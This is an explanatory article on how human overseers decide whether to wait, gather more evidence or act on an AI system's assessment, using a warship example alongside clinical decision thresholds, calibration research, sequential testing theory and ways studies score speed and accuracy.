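# Waiting or acting on an AI assessment: how human overseers decide, and how the decision is studied

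## What an overseer decides when an AI assessment arrives

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. Much of this work consists of one recurring decision, in which the person supervising the system (the overseer) settles what to do about an AI assessment, and when. An AI assessment is the system's statement of what the situation is, sometimes with a recommended action, made while evidence is still coming in.

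In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) gave 126 people recruited online a laboratory task in which each steered a ship among six others on a display. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by closing the distance or shadowed it by copying its moves. The other five followed their own courses. Every ship kept to its plan on only about three moves in four and otherwise went in an arbitrary direction, so a single move was weak evidence of a ship's intentions. A program marked one ship as hostile, and the mark became more reliable as the ships kept moving.

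From the sixth move, the program coloured the most likely suspect yellow, and it recalculated after each move. It was a simple counting algorithm, but it put participants in the same position as a more elaborate AI system would. In simulations with simple steering patterns, its accuracy levelled off at about 94% after roughly 24 moves. Participants could stop after any move from the fifth to the 35th, and then had to name the hostile ship and its behaviour.

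Once a ship turns yellow, the operator can act on the assessment, reject it, or wait. Rejecting means deciding against it on the evidence already available, for example because the yellow ship has been sailing in a rectangle like any other patrol. Waiting means putting off the decision to get more evidence. Passing the case to a senior colleague also counts as waiting, at least in terms of time.

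### Passive waiting and checking

Passive waiting takes time, but evidence arrives without the overseer doing anything, as when a radar adds new positions on every sweep. In checking, the overseer seeks out evidence, for example by radioing the ship, sending a drone to look, or changing course to see who follows. Checking also takes time, as well as effort and attention, and it may involve some danger.

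Participants in Patton and colleagues' task could not wait passively, because the other ships moved only when their own ship did. Each further piece of evidence took a click, at least a second, and the effort of keeping six tracks apart in memory. The quality of the evidence also depended on how participants steered. Someone who happened to steer the same way as a harmless patrolling ship made it look like a shadower, and the program might then highlight it. More checking, if done badly, can therefore strengthen a wrong assessment. The effort involved also makes it harder to interpret an early stop. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) note in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* that operators do not typically collect enough evidence to decide well, but a person who stops early may have misjudged the evidence or may just be tired of clicking.

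Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in similar terms. Overseers look for cues and collect evidence until it warrants an intervention, and the time between a cue and the failure it signals limits how long they can keep collecting.

Because of that limit, waiting is a choice with consequences, even though it feels neutral. If the operator is still watching a hunting ship close in when the last useful moment to respond passes, the outcome is the same as if they had rejected the assessment, except that nobody decided on it. Gaube and colleagues give a medical example, an AI tool that flags bleeding in head scans, and list three risks of the task: missed findings, unnecessary interventions and delayed diagnosis. Delay can cause harm even when the diagnosis is correct.

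### What the choice depends on

Whether to wait depends on how sure the assessment is, what each kind of error costs, and what delay costs.

An assessment's stated confidence is useful to an overseer only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the assessment is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 ships that a display marks as hostile with 80% confidence should turn out to be hostile. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, overconfident models fail on hard cases without warning, and underconfident ones waste further review on easy cases. Asking a language model how sure it is does not solve the problem, according to the survey, because the answer is unreliable and changes with the wording of the question.

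A useful assessment needs discrimination as well as calibration. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) defines discrimination as whether confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. If the display gave each of the six ships a one-in-six chance of being hostile on every trial, it would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the six is hostile, but it wouldn't help the overseer tell which one. The paper found datasets on which a model gave much the same confidence to its right and wrong answers.

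A subtler version of this fault affects the decision to wait. Patton and colleagues' program was right 87% of the time overall. If it had printed "87%" beside each highlight, the label would have been correct on average but too high for the early highlights and too low for the late ones, so the operator could not have used it to tell whether waiting a few more moves would help. The actual program printed no probability. Half of the participants instead saw a line of text with a count, for example that a ship had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves, and had to judge for themselves how strong that evidence was.

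A false alarm is acting when there is no need, such as reporting a harmless patrol ship as hostile, and a miss is failing to act when there is a need, such as leaving a hostile ship unreported. When exactly one of six ships is hostile, a participant who names the wrong ship makes both errors at once. An AI system can do the same, and the combination may do more harm than the two errors do separately. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a fault-detection study by Müller and colleagues (2024) that found this when an AI missed the target and also highlighted a sound area.

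False alarms and misses rarely do equal harm. When an automatic train brakes for something that is not a person, the result may be no more than a late train, so it makes sense to brake on weak evidence. A warship has no comparably minor error, since a false alarm can mean firing on a fishing boat. From the losses each error would cause, one can calculate an action threshold, the probability above which acting has the lower expected loss. These losses are hard to estimate, partly because a false alarm can also make the next decision worse. The train paper notes that false alarms have often hurt people's performance and their trust in automation more than misses did, although one comparison of easy false alarms with easy misses found similar effects on trust.

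The harm from deciding later depends more on the situation than on the AI. An operator could face the same yellow mark, with the same reliability, whether a ship is shadowing from a distance or hunting and closing in. Waiting five more moves would do little harm in the first case and could be fatal in the second.

### Actions that can and cannot be undone

All of this changes if the overseer can undo the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software tools), calls an action reversible if a second action can cancel its effect, and irreversible if no such action exists or its cost is prohibitive. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends partly on the cost of undoing it. A change of course is reversible, a missile launch is irreversible, and a radio warning falls in between, because the operator can withdraw it but the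 other crew will still know that someone has noticed them.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes the same point about software, noting that readers may remember a public message after its author deletes it. Even an action that can be compensated for later may do serious harm first. The paper sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far people can recover from them, and by default its software asks for a person's approval on the upper three.

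If an action is reversible, an overseer who acts on a false alarm has to undo the action and accept whatever happened in the meantime. Acting may even be the quickest way to learn whether the assessment is right. For example, an operator can turn the ship and watch which contact turns with it. Once an overseer takes an irreversible action, they can no longer choose differently, while waiting keeps the choice open.

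An overseer in doubt about an irreversible action should not always wait, because delay can be irreversible too. The operator cannot push a hunting ship back out of range once it has arrived, and *Revisable by Design* itself treats the time an agent has spent as unrecoverable.

The hard case, an action that can't be undone, appears to be uncommon for software agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew on nearly a million agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each action in isolation, so the figure may not capture a series of individually harmless steps that together can't be undone.

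### Agreeing with the machine, and agreeing too easily

Compliance is the share of cases in which the overseer's decision matches the AI assessment. An operator whose decision matches the assessment in 17 of 20 trials has a compliance of 85%. Research on alarms uses the word more narrowly. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action that an alert cues, and distinguishes it from reliance, the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert.

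High compliance is desirable when the aid is accurate. But the compliance rate doesn't distinguish an operator who studies all six tracks before agreeing with the program from one who agrees without looking. Cases where the AI is wrong are more informative. Patton and colleagues' participants still agreed with it in 71% of those cases, compared with 87% of all trials, which suggests that at least some of them were weighing the evidence for themselves.

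Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated assessment without weighing the other evidence, as when the operator names the yellow ship without checking how the other five have moved. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call this the weak form in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. In the strong form, the operator has seen that the yellow ship is only patrolling and names it anyway. They regard the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as deference to the machine. Both forms require contrary evidence to be available to the operator, so following a wrong highlight when nothing on the screen contradicts it is an error but not automation bias.

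The bias also causes errors when the program highlights nothing. If an operator therefore overlooks a ship that is plainly closing in, researchers call this an error of omission, and they call acting on a wrong cue an error of commission.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies by Romeo and Conti (2025), relates an earlier finding that people are more likely to trust an automated output unduly when it is harder to verify. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requires overseers to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Overseers who are aware of this tendency may still lack the time or means to check the output. People also sometimes trust automation too little. Jovchevski and colleagues point to experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm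 make mistakes overrode it even though it outperformed them.

### The same choice on other screens

A clinician who receives an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can withhold treatment, order further tests or treat at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out these three options for physicians in general.

When an AI system nominates a target, a commander can approve the strike, refuse it, or delay it for further review. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that Israeli analysts using Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets during the Gaza war, sometimes spent only a few seconds reviewing each name. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, Jovchevski and colleagues regard this as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

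A person who supervises a software agent has to decide whether to wait or act whenever the agent requests permission for its next step. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the dilemma that with too many approval prompts users click "approve" by reflex, and with too few the agent can do irreversible damage. Alternatively, the agent can run freely while the person interrupts when something looks wrong. Hesitating over an approval prompt keeps the agent stopped, whereas hesitating to interrupt lets it continue. Anthropic found that people who use its coding agent tend to start with approval prompts and move towards interrupting as they gain experience.

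## When more evidence is worth the delay

Suppose an overseer on a warship must decide whether to fire on an approaching contact that an AI system has marked as hostile. A false alarm (firing on a harmless vessel) does 100 units of harm, and a miss (not firing on a hostile one) does only 25, because the ship has other defences and the contact may turn away. Correct decisions do no harm.

If p is the probability that the contact is hostile, firing has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), and holding fire has an expected loss of 25 × p. The two are equal at the action threshold:

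p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)) = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

The overseer loses less on average by firing when the probability that the assessment is right is above 0.8, and by holding when it is below. This threshold, p*, depends only on the losses from each kind of error, not on the quality of the AI system. If those losses were swapped, p* would be 0.2, and the overseer should act on many assessments that are probably wrong.

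The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived this threshold for treatment decisions in 1975, and added two thresholds for testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review attempts to estimate the treatment threshold for tuberculosis. In their version, the harm of a miss is the difference in outcome between treating a sick patient and leaving the same patient untreated. So the 25 in the example is the harm that firing would have prevented, which may be much less than the total harm a hostile ship can do.

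### The value of one more look

Suppose the AI assessment is 0.70. The expected loss is 30 from firing now and 17.5 from holding, so an overseer who had to decide at once would hold. But the overseer could also send a drone, whose camera evidence is independent of the radar data behind the AI assessment. The drone reports "hostile" for 90% of hostile ships (its hit rate) and for 10% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

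If 700 of 1,000 such contacts are hostile, the drone reports "hostile" for 630 of them and for 30 of the 300 harmless ones. The probability of hostility among those 660 contacts is 0.95, so the overseer fires, and the 30 false alarms produce a loss of 3,000. The drone reports "harmless" for the other 270 harmless ships and 70 hostile ones. The probability of hostility in this group is 0.21, so the overseer holds, and the 70 misses produce a loss of 1,750. The total loss is 4,750, or 4.75 per contact, compared with 17.5 without the look. The look is therefore worth 12.75 per contact, and the overseer should take it if the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

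*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss from using a signal optimally. This value can never be negative because an optimal user can always ignore the signal, but real users can do worse than an optimal user.

The same drone is worth very different amounts depending on where the AI assessment starts:

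| AI assessment | Better action without the look | Expected loss without the look | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | hold | 5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | hold | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.70 | hold | 17.5 | 12.75 |
| 0.80 | either | 20 | 16 |
| 0.90 | fire | 10 | 6.75 |
| 0.97 | fire | 3 | 0.28 |

The value of more evidence peaks at the action threshold, where acting and holding back look equally good to the overseer, and falls to zero once no result could change the decision. At 0.20, even a report of "hostile" raises the probability only to 0.69, below the threshold of 0.8. For this drone, another look can change the decision only between 0.31 and 0.97. De Rooij and colleagues call the ends of this range the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold. Delay narrows the range from both sides. If the time lost to the look counts as a loss of 5, looking is worthwhile only between 0.46 and 0.92.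 A sufficiently confident AI assessment can therefore lead a rational overseer to stop looking.

Doctors' decisions show how much the range shifts with the stakes. One study in the tuberculosis review presented clinicians with hypothetical HIV patients and inferred the thresholds from their choices. For a stable inpatient with possible tuberculosis, the treatment threshold was a 79.6% probability of the disease, and a rapid molecular test was worth doing between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable inpatient, the treatment threshold was 3.4%, and testing was worth doing only between 0.08% and 23%. Above 23%, the clinician should start treating the unstable patient without waiting for the test, while a stable patient with a probability just above 23% should be tested first.

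### When the stated confidence is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that the AI's stated probability is accurate. Suppose the AI gives 0.97, but only 70% of the contacts that receive this figure are hostile. An overseer who believes 0.97 expects the drone to reduce the expected loss by only 0.28, and so fires at once if delay would add more than that. The true expected loss of firing is 30, not 3. Using the drone first would have lowered it to 4.75, a reduction of about 25, which is some ninety times what the overseer expected.

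Gaps of about this size do occur. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared the stated confidence of question-answering systems with their accuracy. When OpenAI's model gave a confidence between 90 and 100, its confidence averaged about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. The test did not involve judgements about ships, so the figures only indicate the scale of the problem. In the ship example, an overseer who believes 0.98 sees no value in the drone, because even a report of "harmless" would leave the probability at 0.84 and the overseer would fire anyway. At the true rate of 0.82, the look is worth about 14. A regulation requiring the look would not recover this value unless the 0.98 were also corrected, because the overseer would fire whatever the drone reported.

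Overconfidence can also lead to unnecessary checking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its stated probabilities averaged 0.617, and the observed rate was 0.103. (Choosing problems by the model's own estimate probably widened the gap, because this favours estimates that are too high.) In the ship example, an AI assessment of 0.617 lies below the action threshold, so an overseer who trusted it would hold fire and pay up to 10 for the drone. If the true probability were 0.103, the look would be worth nothing. An inflated estimate can make people act too soon if it falls above the threshold, or check too much if it falls below.

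An overseer can correct a badly calibrated assessment without changing the AI system by recording how often each stated confidence level turns out to be right and using that rate in place of the stated figure. This works only if the stated figures carry some information, and Khaitan and colleagues found that the model more often than not gave higher probabilities to the problems it went on to resolve. A software update can invalidate the correction, even if it improves accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models are not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Calibration can also change with the evidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Anthropic's model was close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

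### When the look shares the AI's evidence

Suppose that instead of sending a drone, the overseer opens the radar plot the AI system used for its assessment and also reads it as hostile. If this reading only repeats the AI's, it adds no evidence and the probability is still 0.70. An overseer who mistakenly treats the two readings as independent will raise the probability to 0.95 and fire. At the correct probability of 0.70, firing has an expected loss of 30, compared with 17.5 for holding, so looking again has made the decision worse.

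Even partial overlap with the AI's assessment can remove nearly all of a second look's value. Suppose the second look repeats the AI's verdict half the time, whatever the truth, and otherwise performs like the drone. It will report "hostile" for 95% of hostile ships but also for 55% of harmless ones, and its value drops from 12.75 to about 0.13. At three-quarters overlap, an overseer who treats the look as independent of the AI loses 23.7 on average, compared with 17.5 for one who never looks.

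Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their mathematical model of it, a person and an AI system each draw on a common pool of cues, and the overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. When the overlap is small, even a person who neglects it gains from the AI's advice. When it is moderate, the advice makes the person's decisions worse unless the AI is good enough to outweigh the double counting. When it is large, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the two together. The overlap stays about the same as the AI improves by absorbing more of the same pool, but it changes if the pool itself changes, for instance when someone adds a new kind of sensor.

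Two independent pieces of evidence can justify acting when neither would alone. In an example from the same paper, 0.1% of patients have a disease, and a physician and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. With an action threshold of 80%, a patient would be treated only if both the physician and the AI flagged the disease.

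A second source helps more if it tends to be right where the AI is wrong. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when the AI's errors and the person's are negatively correlated, the person can find strategies guaranteed to improve on deciding alone, even without knowing exactly how good each source is. The overseer's choice of what to check therefore depends on which inputs the AI used. If it used the radar plot, a radio call to the contact will usually be more informative than a closer look at the plot, even if radar is the better instrument.

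### What delay costs

So far, the loss from delay has been a single number to compare with the value of the look, but in many cases it arises because the action becomes less effective. If firing would prevent only 15 of the 25 units of harm by the time the drone reports, the overseer at 0.70 has an expected loss of 11.05 after the look. That is still better than 17.5 without the look, but the delay has removed about half of the look's value. At 0.90, the expected loss is 10 for firing at once and 11.35 for waiting for the drone, so the overseer should fire.

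In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, first published in 1991, Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) also point out that the action threshold rises as the benefit of acting decays. In the ship example, it rises from 0.8 to 100 / 115, or about 0.87. An overseer who waits therefore needs more certainty than before, and evidence that would have justified firing a minute ago may no longer be enough.

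Horvitz and Rutledge applied this to emergency medicine in a program called Protos. It calculated the probability that a patient had a life-threatening breathing disorder, which called for dangerous ventilation therapy, rather than a minor reaction. The patient went untreated while the calculation ran, so Protos repeatedly estimated whether more computing was worth the delay. With the disorder's full urgency, it stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against ventilation. When Horvitz and Rutledge made the case less urgent but kept the evidence the same, it ran for 40 seconds, until it could prove that the probability was below the threshold for ventilation, and gave the same advice.

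Waiting sometimes does little harm up to a certain point and much more after it. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) calls this a deadline and distinguishes it from urgency, where the harm grows steadily with every moment of delay. An untreated infection is urgent in this sense. A ship that hasn't come within weapons range is closer to a deadline, and an overseer who knows the range loses little by using all the time before the ship reaches it. Mistaking a deadline for urgency leads the overseer to act before gathering evidence that was worth waiting for, and treating an infection as if it had a deadline lets the patient deteriorate.

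### Several looks in a row

Often the overseer can look more than once and needs a rule for when to stop. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, the starting point for most later work. After each look, the overseer multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by the likelihood ratio of the result, which is how many times more likely that result is from a hostile ship than from a harmless one. For the drone, a report of "hostile" multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a report of "harmless" divides them by 9. The overseer acts if the odds cross an upper boundary, holds if they cross a lower one, and otherwise looks again.

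The boundaries follow from the error rates that the overseer will accept. With 1% for each kind of error and even odds at the start, they lie at 99 to 1 and 1 to 99. When one kind of report leads the other by two, the odds are 81 to 1, just short of the boundary. A lead of three brings them to 729 to 1, so the overseer stops there. This takes three looks if they all agree and about 3.7 on average, and because 729 overshoots the boundary, the error rate is only 0.14%. Someone who fixed the number of looks in advance and went with the majority would need nine to get below that rate. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as those of a sequential test of this kind needs fewer observations on average.

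The overseer weighs new reports starting from the AI assessment. An assessment of 0.70 is odds of 2.3 to 1, so a lead of two "hostile" reports is enough to fire, while dismissing the contact takes a lead of three "harmless" ones. At 0.97, one "hostile" report is enough to fire, and dismissing the contact takes a lead of four "harmless" ones. If the 0.97 should have been 0.70, the odds remain too high after every report.

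Wald's boundaries depend on error rates. To include the losses from errors and delay, suppose each drone look counts as a loss of 2 for the time it takes. The AI assessment is 0.70, and the first look comes back "harmless", which lowers the probability to 0.21. One more look cannot change the decision, since a "hostile" report would only bring the probability back to 0.70, still below the threshold. Under the single-look rule, the overseer should therefore stop and hold. But two "hostile" reports in a row would raise the probability to 0.95, above the threshold. Looking once more, and then again only if that report is "hostile", reduces the expected loss from errors by about 3.4 and adds an expected loss of about 2.5 from delay, so stopping is a small mistake. Protos also judged each step by itself, because judging whole sequences takes computing time that a patient may not have.

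Repeated looks with one sensor are also rarely as independent as Wald's test requires. If the drone mistakes a crane for a gun mount, it will probably do so again from the same angle.

### Why the boundaries close in

In the test as Wald framed it, the boundaries stay where they are however long the decision takes. A deadline changes that. In the drone example, with a cost of 2 per look, the range in which another look pays depends on how many looks the overseer can still fit in:

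| Looks still possible | Look again if the probability lies between |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 and 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.16 and 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.37 and 0.95 |
| 0 | no range: fire above 0.80, hold below |

The contact at 0.21 is worth another look only if there is time for two, because one look alone could not change the decision. As time runs out, the range in which waiting is worthwhile shrinks to the action threshold, and the overseer acts on evidence that would not have been enough earlier.

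Frazier and Yu proved in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that the two boundaries never move apart, even when the decision-maker does not know exactly when the deadline will fall. If the deadline is certain to come eventually, the boundaries meet at some finite time. But if missing the deadline is less than half as bad as a wrong decision, a person in doubt may prefer to let the time run out, and the boundaries may move apart as the deadline nears. An overseer whose system falls back on a harmless default when nobody answers is in this position.

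Even without a deadline, boundaries should close if the overseer doesn't know how hard the case is. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, showed that constant boundaries are optimal when only two states of the world are possible and every moment of looking carries the same penalty. When the person must also learn how large the difference between the options is, the optimal boundaries fall towards zero. If a long run of evidence is still evenly balanced, the options probably differ little, and looking further would gain little. In the ship example, an overseer whose ten drone reports split five to five should mainly doubt the drone. A sensor that is right 90% of the time produces such a split about once in 670 tries, while a sensor no better than a coin does so about one time in four.

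People seem to do something like this without being told. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, had four people judge whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, over thousands of trials of varying difficulty. Partway through, without announcing it, the experimenters began to cancel a small share of the trials in which the participant had not answered by a hidden deadline. The participants became faster and less accurate. Their boundaries, reconstructed from their choices and response times, had already declined within each trial before the change and declined more steeply after it, close to the optimal policy. Four practised observers spending a few seconds on each judgement are in a very different situation from a crew on a ship's bridge, but people at least seem able to make the adjustment.

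### Before an act that the overseer cannot undo

At an AI assessment of 0.90, the contact is above the action threshold, so firing is right if the overseer must choose between firing and holding for good. But the overseer can also hold for now and fire later. In the table of look values, a look with the drone is worth 6.75 at an assessment of 0.90, and an overseer who fires as soon as the probability passes 0.8 gives up that value.

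Now suppose the overseer can destroy the missile in flight, at a loss of 10, if the drone reports "harmless" in time. Firing first and looking afterwards has an expected loss of 5.05, against 3.25 for looking first. Waiting is now worth only 1.8, so the overseer should fire at once if the loss from delay is greater than that. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open its option value. In this example, the overseer should accept a loss from delay of up to 1.8 if the missile can be destroyed in flight and up to 6.75 if it cannot, although the probability and the drone are the same.

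Much of the earlier theory explained such waiting by randomness in the world. In aircraft collision avoidance, for instance, the approaching plane may change course, so it can be best to delay the advice until it is clear whether to climb or descend. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, asked whether delay can be optimal when nothing moves at random. In their model, a decision-maker with exact control over its movement has to travel to one of two places to collect a reward. One reward is known. The other is fixed but unknown, and the decision-maker learns about it from noisy observations at set times. The model penalizes both waiting and moving.

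Delay was still often optimal, especially when the two rewards were close together relative to the noise and the penalty for waiting was small. In the computed paths, the decision-maker stays between the two places or drifts slowly towards the more likely one, although it has time to reach either before the next observation. The result held for two quite different laws of motion, which suggests that it does not depend on the details of one model. Uncertainty about a fixed fact can be enough to justify waiting, even when the situation is not changing.

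The paper also proves a limit on how long such waiting can be worthwhile. When the noise has a constant standard deviation σ, one further observation after the first j can raise the expected reward by at most σ / √(2π·j(j + 1)). With σ = 0.5, that is 0.14 after the first observation and 0.024 after the eighth. In Wang and colleagues' worked case, no observation after the eighth could raise the expected reward enough to cover its cost, whatever the earlier ones had shown. The proof requires the cost of waiting for one observation to exceed the cost of travelling to a reward, so the limit is not guaranteed when the cost of waiting is very low.

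A last result is that when observations become sharper closer to the uncertain reward, the best path sometimes leads towards it, even though the known reward currently looks better, because the closer view is worth the detour. A captain who steers towards a suspicious contact to identify it does the same, accepting a longer way back if the contact is a trawler.

### Inputs an overseer rarely has

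The rule minimises expected loss. To apply it, an overseer needs the loss from each type of error, a calibrated probability, the hit and false-alarm rates of the next look, how much that look overlaps with the AI's evidence, and the loss from delay. The rule also treats each case separately, whereas an overseer with several contacts must neglect the others while looking at one.

An organisation can supply some of these. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, written for American national security agencies, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) recommend testing a system under conditions like those of actual use and telling users what its performance figures mean, for example as a probability based on its sensitivity and specificity (the hit rate, and one minus the false-alarm rate). The costs are harder to supply, because someone has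 to value a harmless crew and a damaged warship in the same units. Horvitz and Rutledge got their figures through a procedure that no one carries out on a ship's bridge at night. They asked an emergency physician, one of the two authors, what risk of instant death would be acceptable to avoid the illness altogether, then repeated the question for later and later treatment.

The threshold people state may bear little relation to the harm done by each kind of error. De Rooij and colleagues report that for one form of tuberculosis the calculated treatment threshold is around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. A threshold of 2% to 3% implies that a miss is 32 to 49 times as bad as a false alarm, while a threshold of 50% implies that they are equally bad. The physicians' estimates of the separate risks were close to the published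 ones, but the thresholds differed once they combined those risks. Part of the reason seems to be that they minded a death caused by needless treatment more than one caused by leaving the disease untreated. This is not obviously an error. If the physicians really do consider harm they inflict to be worse, then the formula weighs the harms wrongly and their intuition is closer to being right.

The consequences of a wrong decision may also change with the evidence. According to *The threshold model revisited*, the classic model treats probabilities and utilities as independent. On a warship the two are often linked, because a contact that turns towards the ship and speeds up is both more likely to be hostile and more dangerous if it is. The probability that the contact is hostile then rises while the threshold for acting falls.

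Rough figures can be enough to decide. If the overseer at 0.70 knows only that the loss from a miss is between 10 and 50, the independent drone look is worth between 3.3 and 23.5. If the loss from delay is 2, the overseer should send the drone anywhere in that range. If the loss from delay is 8, the decision depends on the loss from a miss, so that is the figure to discuss before the ship sails.

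## How studies score speed and error together

To judge whether people waited long enough, an experimenter usually has to combine data on which answers were right with data on how long people took.

Suppose team A, a person working with an AI system, gets 90 of 100 cases right and takes 20 seconds over each. Team B gets 80 right at 10 seconds each. In a minute, A averages 2.7 correct decisions and 0.3 errors, and B averages 4.8 correct decisions and 1.2 errors. If each error cancels out k correct decisions, A scores 2.7 − 0.3k and B scores 4.8 − 1.2k. The scores are equal when k = 2.1 / 0.9, or about 2.3, so B is the better team only if an error cancels out fewer correct decisions than that.

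Researchers who rank teams by correct decisions per minute set k to zero, usually without stating it. Someone who guesses randomly between two options once per second averages 30 correct answers a minute and beats both teams on this score. Dividing average time by accuracy inverts the same score into seconds per correct decision, which is 22.2 for A and 12.5 for B.

Any score per minute also relies on a team that finishes early having another case to start. When one case arrives each minute, B's speed helps only if delay does harm. A makes 0.1 fewer errors per case but takes 10 seconds longer, so A is better if one error does more harm than 100 seconds of delay. Reporting accuracy and time separately lets readers weigh errors against delay themselves, but each of the usual measures can mislead in a different way.

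### Response time and evidence steps

Response time is the interval between two timestamps, and the experimenter chooses when it starts. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed an automated aid's verdict for a second before the image that participants had to judge, so a clock started at the image would miss the time spent reading the advice. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, displayed the advice next to the aircraft it was about. Their participants took about two seconds per decision, so starting the clock a second earlier or later would change the measured time substantially.

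Average response time also depends on which decisions the researchers include. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) dropped decisions more than two standard deviations from a participant's average time. This can exclude delays caused by interruptions, but in a study of waiting, the longest times may be the interesting ones. Missed decisions have no response time, so a team that often misses the deadline can still have a good average.

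Some researchers use response time as a measure of trust. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes their reasoning that a fast decision implies trust in the system, while a slow one implies that the person wants to think before complying. But a fast decision may equally mean that the case was easy.

To count evidence steps, researchers need a task that releases evidence in pieces, such as ship positions or test results, and a log of each piece the person saw. The count fits the theory better than time does, because a fast reader and a slow reader who both stop after five reports have demanded the same amount of evidence. But it treats a decisive report and a redundant one as equal. In the ship task, Patton and colleagues found that participants who took more steps were more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but this correlation between participants doesn't show that any one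 of them would have gained by taking more.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

To measure accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, a researcher must know the truth in every case. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose operator X reports 90% of hostile ships and 30% of harmless ones as hostile, while operator Y reports 70% and 10%. If half the ships are hostile, both are right 80% of the time. If one in ten is hostile, X's accuracy falls to 72% and Y's rises to 88%, although neither has changed how they work.

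Signal detection theory removes this dependence by separating how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how ready they are to say "hostile". It assumes that each ship produces a reading on an internal scale of evidence. Hostile ships tend to produce higher readings, but the two spreads overlap, and the person says "hostile" when the reading passes a cut-off called the criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, in standard deviations. Bias (c) is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them:

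d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. X and Y both have a sensitivity of 1.8. Their biases are −0.38 and +0.38, so X is more inclined than Y to report a ship.

People with equal sensitivity can get different results. In the warship example, a false alarm meant a loss of 100 and a miss a loss of 25. With half the ships hostile, X loses an average of 16.25 per contact and Y loses 8.75. Someone who never fires loses 12.5, which is less than X.

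Sensitivity also depends on assumptions that researchers can't always check, such as that both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide. Perfect scores are another problem, because z of 100% is infinite. Bartlett and McCarley added half a response to each count, a standard correction. With it, someone who detects all of 10 hostile ships gets a z of 1.69, and someone who detects all of 50 gets 2.33. Two people with perfect scores can therefore get different sensitivities because one experiment was longer.

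### Compliance when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Overseers with the same overall compliance can respond to an AI system's errors in opposite ways. For example, a system might be right in 90 of 100 two-way decisions. One overseer agrees with it in 85 of those 90 and rejects all 10 of its errors. Another agrees in only 75 of the 90 and accepts all 10 errors. Both comply 85% of the time, but the first is right 95 times and the second 75 times.

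*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* scored the acceptance of correct advice and the rejection of incorrect advice separately. Participants with the more reliable aid accepted correct advice more often and decided faster, but they were no better at rejecting incorrect advice. A single compliance rate would have shown only that people followed the more reliable aid more often.

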